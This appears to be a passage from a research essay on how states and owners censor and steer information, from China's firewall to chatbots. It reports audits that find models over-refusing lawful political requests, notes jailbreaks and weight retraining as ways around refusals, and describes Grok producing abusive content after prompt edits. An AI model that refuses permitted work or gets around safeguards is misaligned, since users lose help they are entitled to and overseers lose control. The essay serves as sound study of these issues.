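The estimate of 448 million assumes that one district, Zhanggong, is typical of China. The last two steps of the calculation also use inconsistent figures for the number of internet users in Jiangxi. Applying Zhanggong's rate of 0.531 to the whole country would give about 328 million. The operation was very large either way, but 448 million is a rough estimate.

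The evidence about what the posts contain is better. King and colleagues found similar content on suspected accounts in 100 other counties. They also privately messaged suspected writers, complimented them on a comment, and asked whether they had experience in "public opinion guidance", the official term for this work. Of those who replied, 59 percent said yes, compared with 57 percent of known writers from the leak and 19 percent of ordinary users.

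King and colleagues infer that the posts are meant to distract people, since changing the subject usually ends an argument faster than joining in. They did not measure whether the distraction works. Some of the writers may simply have been bureaucrats filling a quota with whatever was easiest to write.

### Fear, friction and flooding

Margaret Roberts, one of the three researchers, groups these methods of censorship into fear, friction and flooding in her book *Censored*. Fear is the threat of punishment, which the Chinese government uses particularly against journalists and prominent social media users, as Roberts told Asia Experts Forum in *Molly Roberts on Censored* (2020). Friction, as in the jamming of foreign radio, makes information take more time or money to reach. For instance, a search engine may leave out certain results, or the Great Firewall may block a newspaper that people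 could still read through a virtual private network (VPN), software that routes their traffic through another country. Flooding drowns unwanted information in other material, as the Zhanggong office tried to do after the riots.

Threatening hundreds of millions of people would be expensive and would show them that there was something worth hiding. In *China is weaponizing online distraction*, Roberts explained to Farrell that friction and flooding redirect people without making the censorship obvious. Someone whose page won't load may blame the connection and go elsewhere.

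Roberts therefore compares friction to a tax on information rather than a ban. People willing to put up with the friction tend to be richer, better educated and more interested in politics. She estimates, as quoted in the South China Morning Post's *Censorship in China*, that Twitter's market share in China is 1 to 2 percent of what it would be without the block.

### Free access for students in Beijing

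In *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2019) tested whether difficulty of access was all that kept students at two Beijing universities from foreign news. If it was, the students should start reading foreign news once they could get it easily. The figures here come from the 2018 draft of the paper.

The researchers recruited about 1,800 students and set aside 331 who already used tools to get past the firewall. They gave most of the others a fast VPN, free for 18 months, and kept the rest as a control group. They also encouraged some of the students with the VPN to read foreign news. For two months they sent these students newsletters about blocked websites. For the next two months they sent quizzes that paid $2.50 for a correct answer, which students could find in a couple of minutes on the front page of the *New York Times* Chinese edition.

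Of the students who got only the VPN, 55 percent activated it, while 86 percent of those who won a free subscription to a video service activated that within a week. Even regular VPN users spent almost no time on foreign news. They mostly visited sites such as Google and YouTube, much as many East Germans had turned to western television for entertainment.

The quizzes changed what students read, while the newsletters made little difference. Students who had received the quizzes kept reading the *New York Times* for a year after the payments stopped. They averaged only 3.4 minutes a week, counting those who never activated the VPN, but they read more when the paper carried more stories that Chinese media had suppressed. When the free subscription ended, 23 percent of the encouraged students paid to renew it.

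Fear does not seem to have been the main obstacle, because $2.50 would hardly have persuaded a frightened student to take the risk. Chen and Yang think the students had underestimated how much they would learn. Habit could also explain why they went on reading.

The students' views changed as well. Compared with the control group, the encouraged students

- answered 0.9 more questions correctly in a quiz on seven censored news events,
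- rated their trust in the central government 1.58 points lower on a ten-point scale,
- expected China's economy to grow by 5.92 percent in 2017 instead of 6.82 percent, and
- were more likely to plan on applying to graduate schools abroad, by 13.5 percentage points from a base of 21.1 percent.

They were no more likely to say that they had joined a protest. They knew more about censored events, but not all of their forecasts improved. Their predictions for American growth, for example, were less accurate than the control group's.

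About a quarter of the students dropped out before the final survey, and most of the evidence on attitudes is self-reported. To check for dishonesty at the start, Chen and Yang asked some students directly whether they completely trusted the central government, and asked others in a way that concealed each person's answer. The share who did not completely trust it was 69 percent in the first group and 70 percent in the second, a difference well within the margin of error. However, these were elite students, and other people might respond differently.

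News spread slowly between students. If a student who read foreign news knew about a censored event, a roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to know about it too. Chen and Yang put this rate into a simple model and found that free access alone, even for many more students, would leave most of them uninformed. If every student were also encouraged to read foreign news, the whole student population would eventually be informed. The firewall's strength therefore depends on most people not wanting to cross it, which can change.

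### When a block backfires

China suddenly blocked Instagram in late September 2014, during mass protests in Hong Kong. Millions of people on the mainland had been using it to share photographs, so unlike the Beijing students, they already knew the service they had lost. By 30 September, four of the 50 most popular free apps in China were VPNs, according to ChinaFile's *They Can Take Our Freedom, But They Will Never Take Our Instagram*.

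Hobbs and Roberts (2018), in *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information*, used China's block of Instagram, which was meant to contain news of a protest, to show how a block can widen access. A VPN that restores Instagram also opens every other site behind the firewall. The Open Technology Fund, which finances tools against censorship, notes that the Instagram users who downloaded a VPN after the block could have done so earlier, and that it also gave them access to Twitter, Facebook and Wikipedia. Many began with pictures of pop stars and soon moved on to political material, according to Stanford APARC's *China's Great Firewall Is Built on Friction-based Censorship, Says Margaret Roberts*. As a result of the block, some previously apolitical people learned how to find the news the government had tried to contain.

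A crisis can have the same effect without a new block. *COVID-19 Increased Censorship Circumvention and Access to Sensitive Topics in China* (Chang, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) found that people who got past the firewall during the pandemic also came across sensitive material unrelated to the virus.

These failures were limited. Many Instagram users did not bother to get a VPN, and the Communist Party stayed in power through both episodes. Friction works best when a government applies it steadily, starting before people come to rely on a site.

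### Ruling by information instead of terror

In *Spin Dictators* (2022), Guriev and Treisman make the much broader claim that modern autocrats stay in power more by managing information than by terror. They contrast rulers like Stalin, who wanted people to be afraid, with rulers like Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore, who wanted people to think him competent. Rulers like Lee hold elections, tolerate a few opposition newspapers and keep most of their violence out of sight. Guriev and Treisman's main evidence is that autocrats who came to power in the 2000s killed and imprisoned fewer political opponents than those who came to power in the 1980s.

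The Chinese deletions fit this theory poorly. A ruler who depends on looking competent should remove complaints about corrupt and useless officials, but the censors left most of them up. King and colleagues argue that people under such a government already know of plenty of grievances, so one more adds little danger, and that the complaints help the leadership judge local officials. Guriev and Treisman can reply that China was never their best example because it still relies heavily on fear. For example, it has detained very large numbers of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, in Xinjiang since 2017.

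Other critics doubt that information control is replacing violence. In 2020 the political scientists Andrea Kendall-Taylor, Erica Frantz and Joseph Wright reported in *Foreign Affairs* that autocracies that increased digital repression also tended to increase torture and killing. A low number of killings is also hard to interpret, because a ruler whom everyone already fears has little need to kill.

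A ruler can change methods quickly. Vladimir Putin had been a leading example of the new type, but within days of invading Ukraine in February 2022 his government threatened people with up to 15 years in prison for spreading "false information" about the army. The claim is better at describing the way many autocrats prefer to rule when they feel safe than at predicting what they will do in a crisis.

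### Counting deletions and getting round the wall

When censors delete posts after publication, anyone who has copied the site often enough can compare the versions, count the deletions and work out what worries the government. King and colleagues found signs that unusual deletions came before government action outside the internet. The count always omits posts that a filter blocked and posts that nobody dared to write. To study the filters, the researchers had to submit posts and see what happened. Others have since used a similar method to test whether AI models refuse the same kinds of request.

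People can also get past the firewall because the material still exists on the other side. A block in Beijing doesn't change a newspaper's article on a server abroad, so a reader with a VPN sees the same text as a reader in London. Chen and Yang cite an estimate that only about 3 percent of China's internet users regularly buy tools to get past it. The government could make this harder, and it already cuts off some cheaper VPNs during the national legislature's annual session in March. During their study, it left the tools working for most of the year, presumably because so many businesses in China needed them.

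## How governments and owners steer language models

A reader in Beijing can use a VPN to read a blocked article, but a chatbot's answer has no original to look up, so the user has little to compare it with except another model's answer.

### Three layers of control

Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, sort the methods of control into three layers. A developer can filter the text a model first learns from, and can then train the model further so that it prefers some answers to others. The company that runs the model can also add hidden instructions and filters that act whenever someone uses it.

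| | Filtering training data | Further training | Instructions and filters at run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | The whole training process | The weights | The running service |
| Computing cost | Very high | Moderate to high | Negligible to moderate |
| Expertise | High | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| Ease of change | Moderate to difficult | Moderate | Easy |
| Depth | Fundamental | Persistent | Superficial |

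*The ratings are Ball and Hackemann's own judgements.*

If a developer removes every page about a massacre from the training data, the model can't describe the massacre unless later training or the user's question supplies the facts. A simple filter drops certain websites, or any page that contains a listed word. A classifier, a program trained to sort text into categories, can also catch an unwanted viewpoint in unfamiliar wording. But changing the filter later means training the model again from the start, which few companies or governments can afford. Ball and Hackemann cite a 2024 *Financial Times* report that Chinese companies begin by removing problematic material and building a list of sensitive keywords. *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, has developed a "mainstream values corpus" of approved training text.

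Further training is cheaper than the initial training. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the developer adjusts the first model's weights so that its answers score well. The developer can steer the result by choosing raters whose opinions it favours. Other methods use a written list of principles, against which the model criticises and revises its own drafts. Anthropic, the American company behind the chatbot Claude, calls its version Constitutional AI. To change policy, a developer using such a list may need to do little more than rewrite a sentence and repeat this stage of training. In May 2024 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), revealed plans for a chatbot that would follow political guidelines, including Xi Jinping's 14-point political philosophy.

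Someone with a model's weights can train away the effects of this stage, and users can sometimes bypass them with a jailbreak, a request worded to defeat the model's refusals.

The third layer is the easiest to change. A company can start every conversation with a system prompt, a set of instructions that users normally don't see. It can also run classifiers on the user's question or the model's answer. The company can change the instructions immediately without retraining the model, but this doesn't remove anything the model learned in training.

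### Answers that disappear

In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) looked for this third layer in five Chinese chatbots. In March 2025 they asked each chatbot 80 sensitive questions in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, and repeated every question five times. They also recorded the traffic between each company's server and the browser, so they could read text that did not stay on the screen.

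The services blocked questions at up to three stages: before the model started work, around the time it searched the web, and while it was answering. When asked "Who is the leader of China?", Alibaba's Qwen wrote that it was Xi Jinping, then replaced the answer with a warning about inappropriate content. By then the user's computer had received the original answer.

Of the 240 versions of the questions, Baidu's chatbot blocked 186 at least once, Kimi 117, DeepSeek 88, Qwen 62 and ByteDance's Doubao 14. These figures leave out refusals and official phrases that came from the model itself, so Doubao's low count doesn't show that it is the most open of the five. When the question alone triggered the block, four of the services blocked the same questions every time. Blocking based on the answer was less consistent, probably because a model words its answers differently each time. Of the questions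 whose answers were blocked at least once, fewer than a tenth had them blocked in all five tests.

Ablove and colleagues argue that companies need these crude filters because training alone is too unreliable to satisfy a strict regulator. The filters also reveal the censorship, since a user who watches a paragraph vanish knows that somebody objected to it. A user may notice nothing if the model has been trained to avoid the subject.

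### State media in foreign models

A government can also influence models that it has no power to regulate, because their developers collect training text from the open web. Waight, Yang and colleagues studied this kind of influence by China in *State media control influences large language models* (2026). They started with about 530,000 newspaper articles that followed scripts from the central government and about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's thought. They searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public collection of training text, for documents that shared long runs of words with these articles.

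They found 3.1 million such documents, which was 1.64 percent of the total and about 41 times as many as came from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from about 3 to 24 percent. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. The rest had spread to other sites, so a developer could not remove most of this material by excluding official websites.

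Companies don't publish the training data of their commercial models, so Waight and colleagues tested these models indirectly. They gave each model the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of the state material and checked whether it could complete them. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the phrases, at least as high a share as for common phrases from the Chinese web. This suggests that their training data included the state texts.

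To test whether such text changes a model, the researchers further trained Llama 2, a fairly small open-weight model from Meta, on different kinds of Chinese writing. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model answered Chinese-language questions about China's government more favourably than the original did almost 80 percent of the time. Other state-controlled news on the same topics had a weaker effect. When asked whether China was an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the version with the most scripted training called China a democracy.

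Llama 2 had previously been trained on little Chinese text, so the same articles might affect a large commercial model much less. But commercial models also gave more favourable answers about China in Chinese than in English, and a comparison of 37 countries found a similar pattern where the press was less free. Waight and colleagues think that governments have so far had this influence unintentionally, though they may now start to seek it.

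Independent publishers may be strengthening this influence by keeping their pages out of training data. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched FineWeb, another public collection of training text, for state media, including independent public broadcasters like the BBC. Government-controlled outlets' share of the English pages from this whole group rose from 39 percent in 2013 to 93 percent in 2025. Much of the final jump came when independent outlets told web crawlers not to collect their pages, while controlled outlets mostly left theirs open.

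The 93 percent figure depends on Li and colleagues' use of 2025 ratings for every year. Under those ratings, even the American government's Voice of America counts as controlled. With 2022 ratings, the rise is from 33 to 82 percent. All state media together supplied only 0.19 percent of the English pages in 2025.

State media makes up a far larger share of the pages in smaller languages. It supplied 17.8 percent of the Uyghur pages and 7.8 percent of the Belarusian ones, and in both languages nearly 60 percent of those state media pages came from controlled outlets. Russia's controlled outlets supplied 8.26 million English pages over the whole period, more than the state media of any country except the United States. Such pages can affect a chatbot's answers even after training, because many chatbots search the web before they answer. Li and colleagues found that giving a model a country's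 state media moved its answers on territorial disputes towards that country's claims.

### China's rules for chatbots

China regulates all three layers. Its measures of August 2023 restrict content that threatens the state, forbid content that harms the nation's image, and require AI-generated content to agree with "socialist core values". Most models also need the CAC's approval before release. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in July 2024 that a company must prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test whether its model's answers are safe (quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC*). It must also submit 5,000 to 10,000 questions that the model will decline to answer, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.

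According to the same report, companies must stop serving anyone who asks improper questions three times in a row or five times in a day. To apply this rule, a company has to track each person's questions as well as the model's answers.

The Standardization Administration of China's national standard *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) set more detailed requirements from 1 November 2025. It mainly concerns services that can shape public opinion or have "social mobilization capabilities". King and colleagues found much the same concern with collective action in the deletion of social media posts.

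| Stage | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Choosing sources | Reject a source if more than 5 percent of its content is illegal or "unhealthy" |
| Filtering | Filter all training data, for example by keyword, classifier or manual spot check |
| Safety training | Have at least one reviewer approve every example |
| Testing answers | Keep at least 90 percent of sampled answers free of 31 listed risks |
| Refusals | Refuse obviously extreme questions and obvious attempts to obtain banned content, and answer all others |

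The last rule stops companies from avoiding risk by making their models refuse every question. Tech Jack Solutions, which publishes guidance on AI rules, describes a test with two sets of at least 500 questions each. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of a sample from the first set and no more than 5 percent of a sample from the second. A government that wants its population to use AI has good reason to set the second limit. A model that must say something about a delicate subject can also give the official view.

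DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu helped draft the standard, along with a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. This is another case of delegated enforcement, and here the companies also helped write the rules they will carry out. The standard's translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology doubt how far the government can enforce its stricter parts, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

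According to official figures in Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026), a national enforcement campaign removed 5.61 million items and took action against more than 49,000 accounts. Its stated targets were false information, impersonation, violent or vulgar material and harm to minors. The figures don't show how much of the removed content was political. The CAC said that Doubao, Qwen and two other chatbots had tightened their review of training data and answers.

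Chinese rules in force since 15 July 2026 cover chatbots that offer companionship. Providers may not aim to replace a user's social life or control the user psychologically, and they must warn people who seem to be growing dependent, according to the Hong Kong China News Agency's *中國施行AI擬人互動服務管理辦法* (2026). Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Китай ужесточает контроль над ИИ* (2026) reported that large developers had begun to switch off their AI characters before the rules took effect. The rules appear meant to protect users, but a provider can detect dependence only by monitoring private conversations.

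Much less is public about other authoritarian governments. Ball and Hackemann cite a Freedom House report on state intervention in AI, or attempts to build models that follow the government's politics, in Russia, Belarus, Iran, Vietnam and Thailand.

### The American order on "woke AI"

In July 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", on the language models that federal agencies buy. Its two main requirements, quoted in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026), are that models be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty, and that they be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that don't slant answers towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

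The White House budget office followed with a memo on how agencies should apply these principles. On 20 October 2026 the Pentagon told its buyers that compliance was mandatory and gave them template wording for tenders and contracts. Before buying a model, they must get enough information from the supplier to judge whether the model complies.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for many other agencies, wrote its own AI contract clause. Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies objected to parts of a draft, including its "unbiased AI principles". The final version took effect on 19 October 2026. Where it applies, it overrides any conflicting supplier policy or terms of service, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*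 (2026).

The order is much narrower than China's system. It doesn't regulate what companies' public chatbots may say, and it targets hidden bias in particular, which a critic of political steering might welcome. But "neutral" is a vague standard, and the order's only example of an ideology is one the administration opposes. A company that sells the same model to the government and the public also has a reason to change it for everyone. The Pentagon memo and the GSA clause deal with contracts and paperwork, so they don't show whether any model's answers have changed.

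Ball and Hackemann think the US Constitution would probably stop the government from ordering companies to censor their models. They add that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, might partly protect a private owner who manipulates a model.

### Musk's changes to Grok

Elon Musk's company xAI runs Grok, a chatbot that answers questions publicly on his social network X. Musk has said he would "fix" answers he disagreed with, such as those on left-wing violence. In May 2025, Grok began bringing up a supposed white genocide in South Africa. Ball and Hackemann treat this as a deliberate effort to promote Musk's politics, while xAI said that someone had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation. On either account, a small edit to the system prompt was apparently enough to change Grok's answers.

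That July xAI told Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims and to assume that subjective views taken from the media were biased. Within days Grok was praising Hitler, calling itself MechaHitler and writing graphic rape stories about particular users. The company had to withdraw many of the changes, according to The Argument's *Are you there Grok?*

The same article reports that Grok 4 still scored as left-leaning in one analysis, slightly more so than Claude. A *New York Times* analysis found that Grok had moved right on government and the economy but still leaned left on social questions. The Argument attributes the remaining lean to training, because Grok, like other models, learned mostly from English text with a liberal outlook, and later adjustments don't replace what it learned. This fits Ball and Hackemann's description of run-time control as superficial, although the *New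 York Times* result suggests that persistent effort can partly shift a model's politics.

Musk could change the political behaviour of a widely used model overnight, but he could not reliably control the result. Google had a similar failure when it tried to influence how Gemini depicted people, and it suspended the feature after users published historically inaccurate pictures. Both failures became public because they were obvious, and a subtler change that worked as intended would probably attract far less attention.

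### What officials ask for

China publishes many of its demands on AI companies, but much less is known about what officials elsewhere ask of them in private. In 2026 the Oversight Board, a body that Meta created and funds to advise on content decisions, sent freedom of information requests to 16 agencies in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom. It asked whether the agencies had contacted AI companies to obtain users' prompts or the model's replies, to have a model produce or withhold particular information, or to have it promote or avoid particular opinions.

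Board member Asare-Kyei (2026) reports in *Government Influence on AI Chatbots is a Black Box. That Must Change* that none of the 16 agencies supplied the information. Twelve, including every agency asked in Brazil and the only one asked in Germany, said they did not have it or had no relevant policy. Britain's technology department said a search would cost too much, and did not reply when the board narrowed its request. London's Metropolitan Police would neither confirm nor deny holding most of the information. India's Election Commission cited trade secrets and commercial confidentiality, and South Africa's communications department gave no formal response.

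These replies don't prove that officials are hiding anything, since many of the agencies may never have made such a request. The Election Commission's reply is harder to explain this way, because an agency that has never dealt with an AI company would seem to have no trade secrets to protect, though its officials may have given a standard excuse.

The companies' reports cover only part of the subject. Anthropic and OpenAI publish how many government requests they receive for users' prompts and the model's replies, how many they comply with and how many accounts are affected. OpenAI also publishes its policy on requests to remove or restrict content, and says it may tell the user about a request unless the law forbids it. Asare-Kyei finds almost nothing about the substance of these requests.

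Governments may sometimes influence models without requesting anything. Fortune (2026) reports that the Oversight Board found American models were more than twice as likely to refuse to criticise governments that restrict political speech. Companies may be anticipating what those governments would punish, or the refusals may come from the models' training data.

### Whether alignment helps censors

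Alignment is the work of making AI systems behave as people intend. Ball and Hackemann, who work in the field, argue that its methods can serve censors just as well. Training that teaches a model to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions can also teach it to refuse questions about a massacre. The method does not determine whose intentions the model will follow. When researchers make refusals harder to bypass and classifiers more accurate, they also improve these tools for a government that wants to suppress dissent.

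China's standard is good evidence for this. Its list of 31 risks begins with violations of socialist core values and also includes discrimination and infringements of people's rights, and companies must use the same training and tests for all of them. Better alignment would also help with the problem that Ablove and colleagues found, because a model that reliably avoided a forbidden subject would need no filter to delete its answer in front of the user.

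A government can censor AI without alignment by banning a foreign model, but a ban also takes away the model's other uses. A model aligned to censor can still write code and translate contracts. Some people would stop alignment research altogether because they see jailbreaks as a way to protect freedom, like VPNs. Ball and Hackemann reject this because models without safeguards can help criminals and have harmed vulnerable users. They propose that companies show their training methods to independent auditors, that researchers build tests for suppressed information, and that users have a choice of several competing models.

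Defenders of alignment can also reply that the same methods can teach a model to resist censors. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic tells the model to refuse to help anyone take or keep power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. If that training works, Claude should refuse when an official asks it to pick out dissidents from a list of messages. Earlier information tools had no such defence, since a press printed whatever its operator set in type.

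A model's refusal to help with repression protects people mainly from those who use the model, and much less from those who control its training. Anyone with the weights can train away such refusals as well as censorship, so a dissident could uncensor an open-weight Chinese model, and a ministry could make an open-weight American one help with repression. If a company keeps the weights private, outsiders can do neither, and the model's resistance depends on the company and on any government that can compel it. Training a model to defy its own developer would reduce that dependence, but would also make it harder for the developer to correct the model when its judgement was wrong.

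## What audits of political answers and refusals have found

Outsiders rarely see how a company trained its model, but they can send the model questions and study the answers. Researchers call this an audit. King and colleagues had tested the censors of Chinese websites in a similar way. Researchers can ask a model the same question a hundred times, or change a single word and compare the results.

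### Refusals and errors in Chinese models

Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models. They took the topics from events censored on social media, from Human Rights Watch reports and from Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked. They asked each question once per conversation and held 100 separate conversations with most of the models.

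BaiChuan refused 60 percent of the questions asked in Chinese, DeepSeek about 36 percent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. None of the American models refused more than 3 percent.

Pan and Xu also counted answers that left out the essential facts. DeepSeek gave such answers about 22 percent of the time, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the American models they scored. The rates for the Chinese models BaiChuan and ChatGLM were about 8 percent, within the range for the American models. One answer from a Chinese model said that no official information showed Wei Jingsheng to be a democracy activist. Another answer, about internet censorship, omitted the Great Firewall and said that the government manages the internet "in accordance with the law". A third described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist. That last answer may be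 an ordinary mistake, since models also generate false information about people who rarely appear in their training data.

The gap could have causes other than government rules. Chinese models learn from already censored Chinese text, and some may be less capable. But if censored text were the whole cause, the gap should mostly close when the questions are in English. The models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. On 30 less sensitive questions, the two groups behaved much more alike, which a general weakness would not explain. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in the study from before the 2023 rules took effect, also refused least. This hints that the rules had an effect, but it is only one model, and its academic origins may have made it more open. Most of these models date from 2023, so the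 percentages are now a poor guide to current models.

### One request set in three places

A high refusal rate may only reflect general caution, so Liu and colleagues wrote political requests that differed in one feature at a time. They tested four American models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash), four Chinese models (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6) and two small open-weight models, one from each country.

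The 216 requests covered 18 topics, all of them lawful and peaceful. For the minimum wage, for example, the user named Guangzhou and Wuhan in China, Lyon and Marseille in France, or the invented towns of Riverton and Oakvale. The wording was otherwise the same in all three places. The user either supported or opposed the government, and wanted help either with organising other people or with research and writing to do alone. Each topic was tested with every combination of place, political side and task.

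| Type of request | Chinese models | American models | Small open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set in China | 86.1% | 22.9% | 36.8% |
| Set in a foreign democracy | 24.0% | 0.0% | 22.2% |
| Set in an invented place | 28.5% | 0.3% | 22.2% |
| Organising others | 59.7% | 15.0% | 48.6% |
| Working alone | 32.6% | 0.5% | 5.6% |

*Share of English requests that the models explicitly refused, from Liu and colleagues.*

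Changing the place to China raised the Chinese models' refusal rate by about 62 points. Kimi, for instance, gave a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but it refused for Chinese cities and directed the user to official channels.

To separate the effect of organising from the effect of criticism, we can split the Chinese models' refusals in two ways.

| | Supports the government | Opposes the government |
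|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 23.6% | 41.7% |
| Organising others | 53.7% | 65.7% |

Organising raised refusals by 30.1 points in the first column and 24.0 in the second, an average of about 27. Opposing the government raised them by 18.1 points in the first row and 12.0 in the second, an average of about 15. The Chinese models were more likely to refuse to help organise support for the government than to help write criticism of it. Organising a non-political community event raised refusals by only 8 points, so organising as such was not the main problem. King and colleagues found a similar pattern in deleted posts, where the potential for collective action mattered more to whether a post was deleted than criticism did.

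The models were less selective than the human censors, though. Even averaged over all three places, they refused 42 percent of requests for help with criticism that involved no organising. They could apparently distinguish these requests from those about organising. When Liu and colleagues asked the models to classify the requests instead of carrying them out, three of the four Chinese models labelled solitary criticism correctly 95 percent of the time. The fourth, Doubao, refused to classify some of the requests about organising in China. A company has good reason to refuse this broadly, since it risks much more punishment for an answer that offends the regulator than for a needless refusal. These refusals may hurt the government if complaints about local officials are one of the ways it learns what they are doing.

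The researchers repeated the test of the Chinese models in Chinese. Organising had almost the same effect, 29 points, but the gap between China and foreign countries shrank to about 20 points. One reason is that the models more often avoided the task without refusing, for example by recommending official channels. They did this in 23 percent of their Chinese answers to political requests and 2 percent of their English ones. Counting these answers as refusals widens the gap, but it remains smaller than in English.

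The evidence that Chinese models as a group single out politics is weaker. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues compared harmful political requests, such as help with rigging an election, with other requests of similar severity, such as help with hacking. The gap between Chinese and American models was 18.4 points wider for the political requests, but the test is too small to rule out chance. There are only 70 ways to divide the eight models into two groups of four, and about a quarter of them produce a difference at least this large (p = 0.243). The difference also disappears when GPT-4o and Gemini are excluded.

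The comparison of places is much stronger evidence, but every real foreign country in it was a democracy. A model that tended to refuse requests about protests in any repressive country would also refuse more requests about China, whatever Chinese law required. Almost all of the requests that the American models refused were set in China, which gives some support to this explanation.

### Flyers against kings and presidents

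For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), researchers at the Oversight Board tested ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI in March 2026. They chose five countries that enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five places that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). Each request concerned a named leader, an office, an institution or the government as a whole. The researchers sent every request five times, in English, and collected 13,524 answers.

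| Request | Refusals, free places | Refusals, restrictive countries |
|---|---|---|
| A critical protest flyer or satirical poem | 14% | 34% |
| A yes-or-no opinion | 41% | 41% |
| A justification of violence, or a joke about it | 94% | 92% |

The gap in refusals between free and restrictive places appeared only when users wanted something critical to share with others, and the models refused flyers more often than poems. American models contributed a good deal to the gap. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused 16 percent of the flyers and poems about free places and 59 percent of those about restrictive ones. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick refused none of the first group and 30 percent of the second, while xAI's Grok 4 Fast refused none in either group. The report gives inconsistent rates for some of the Google, DeepSeek and OpenAI models, so the totals are more reliable than any ranking of the models.

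Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a flyer against Donald Trump all five times it was asked, and did so all five times for a flyer against King Charles. It refused all five times for the king of Thailand, the Saudi crown prince and Xi Jinping. When it refused to write a flyer about Turkey's president, its reply gave a rule covering any political figure "regardless of country", although it had written the flyers against Trump and Charles.

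When models did give an opinion, they were more likely to recommend supporting the governments of free places than those of restrictive countries, so a refusal to answer did not necessarily reflect approval of a restrictive government. Models were also more likely to advise against protesting in restrictive countries. Of 232 answers that advised against protest in those countries, 57 percent mentioned risk in their reasoning, compared with 12 percent of 145 such answers about free places.

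DeepSeek-V3 answered all 60 opinion questions about China, and every answer favoured the authorities. The older DeepSeek-R1 favoured China's authorities 84 percent of the time but Turkey's only 2 percent, so it did not favour governments in general.

### One question in two languages

The Oversight Board asked all its questions in English, so it could not detect a difference between languages that Waight and colleagues found in commercial models. If the Chinese state media in a model's training data affects its answers, those answers should be more favorable to China's government in Chinese than in English.

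In one audit, researchers asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and English, then translated the answers into one language. Nine research assistants, who did not know which language each answer came from, chose the answer in each pair that was more favourable to China's government. They chose the answer to the Chinese-language question 75 percent of the time. For questions unrelated to China, they chose it about half the time, as they would by guessing.

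With another model as the judge, the share was 84 percent for GPT-4o and 88 percent for Claude Opus, higher than for the smaller models from the same companies. The pattern also held for real users' questions about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) reports, for example, that ChatGPT said people generally don't consider China a democracy when asked in English, but said it depends on the definition of democracy when asked in Chinese.

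Waight and colleagues then compared 37 countries, each with a language that has at least 70 percent of its speakers there. Where the press was less free, models tended to describe the government more favourably in the national language than in English. In the countries with the freest press, answers were about the same in both languages, or slightly more critical in the national one.

Ordinary writers could produce some of this effect, because people in China may write more favourably about their government than English speakers do, even without an official script. But in the experiment with Llama 2, scripted articles had a stronger effect than other Chinese news on the same topics, so the state's own text probably matters too. We can't tell how much it matters in commercial models, because nobody has trained a large one without it for comparison.

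### Caution, law or training data

Caution may explain much of the Oversight Board's result, since a flyer against the Saudi crown prince could send someone carrying it to prison. The Board emphasises that its requests came from Australia, where such criticism is legal, and worries about demonstrators in Brisbane who want to protest against events in China. But its request for a flyer began "There is a protest in" followed by the name of the country, and didn't place the user in Australia. The Saudi request could reasonably be read as coming from someone in Riyadh. To test the Board's worry directly, researchers would have to request a flyer for a protest in Brisbane.

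Even if the refusals are meant to protect people, they leave opponents of repressive governments with less help than opponents of free ones. Someone in Riyadh may also have more information about the risk than the model has.

The influence of law is harder to establish. Google's Gemini 3 Pro refused a request for a flyer about the Thai king, and the reason it gave was that it could not violate lèse-majesté laws, which forbid insulting a monarch. But the Board warns that a model's explanation of its own behaviour is unreliable. A company might have trained the model to follow such laws, or the model might have learned the connection from thousands of news stories about Thais imprisoned for insulting the king.

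Taiwan is the most useful case for explaining the refusals. It protects free speech, yet it had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5 percent of requests for flyers and poems about Taiwan's authorities, compared with 7.5 percent for the other free places. Taiwanese law can't be the reason. The refusals seem more likely to come from a learned association between Taiwan and a dangerous dispute with China, acquired either from training data or from later training in caution.

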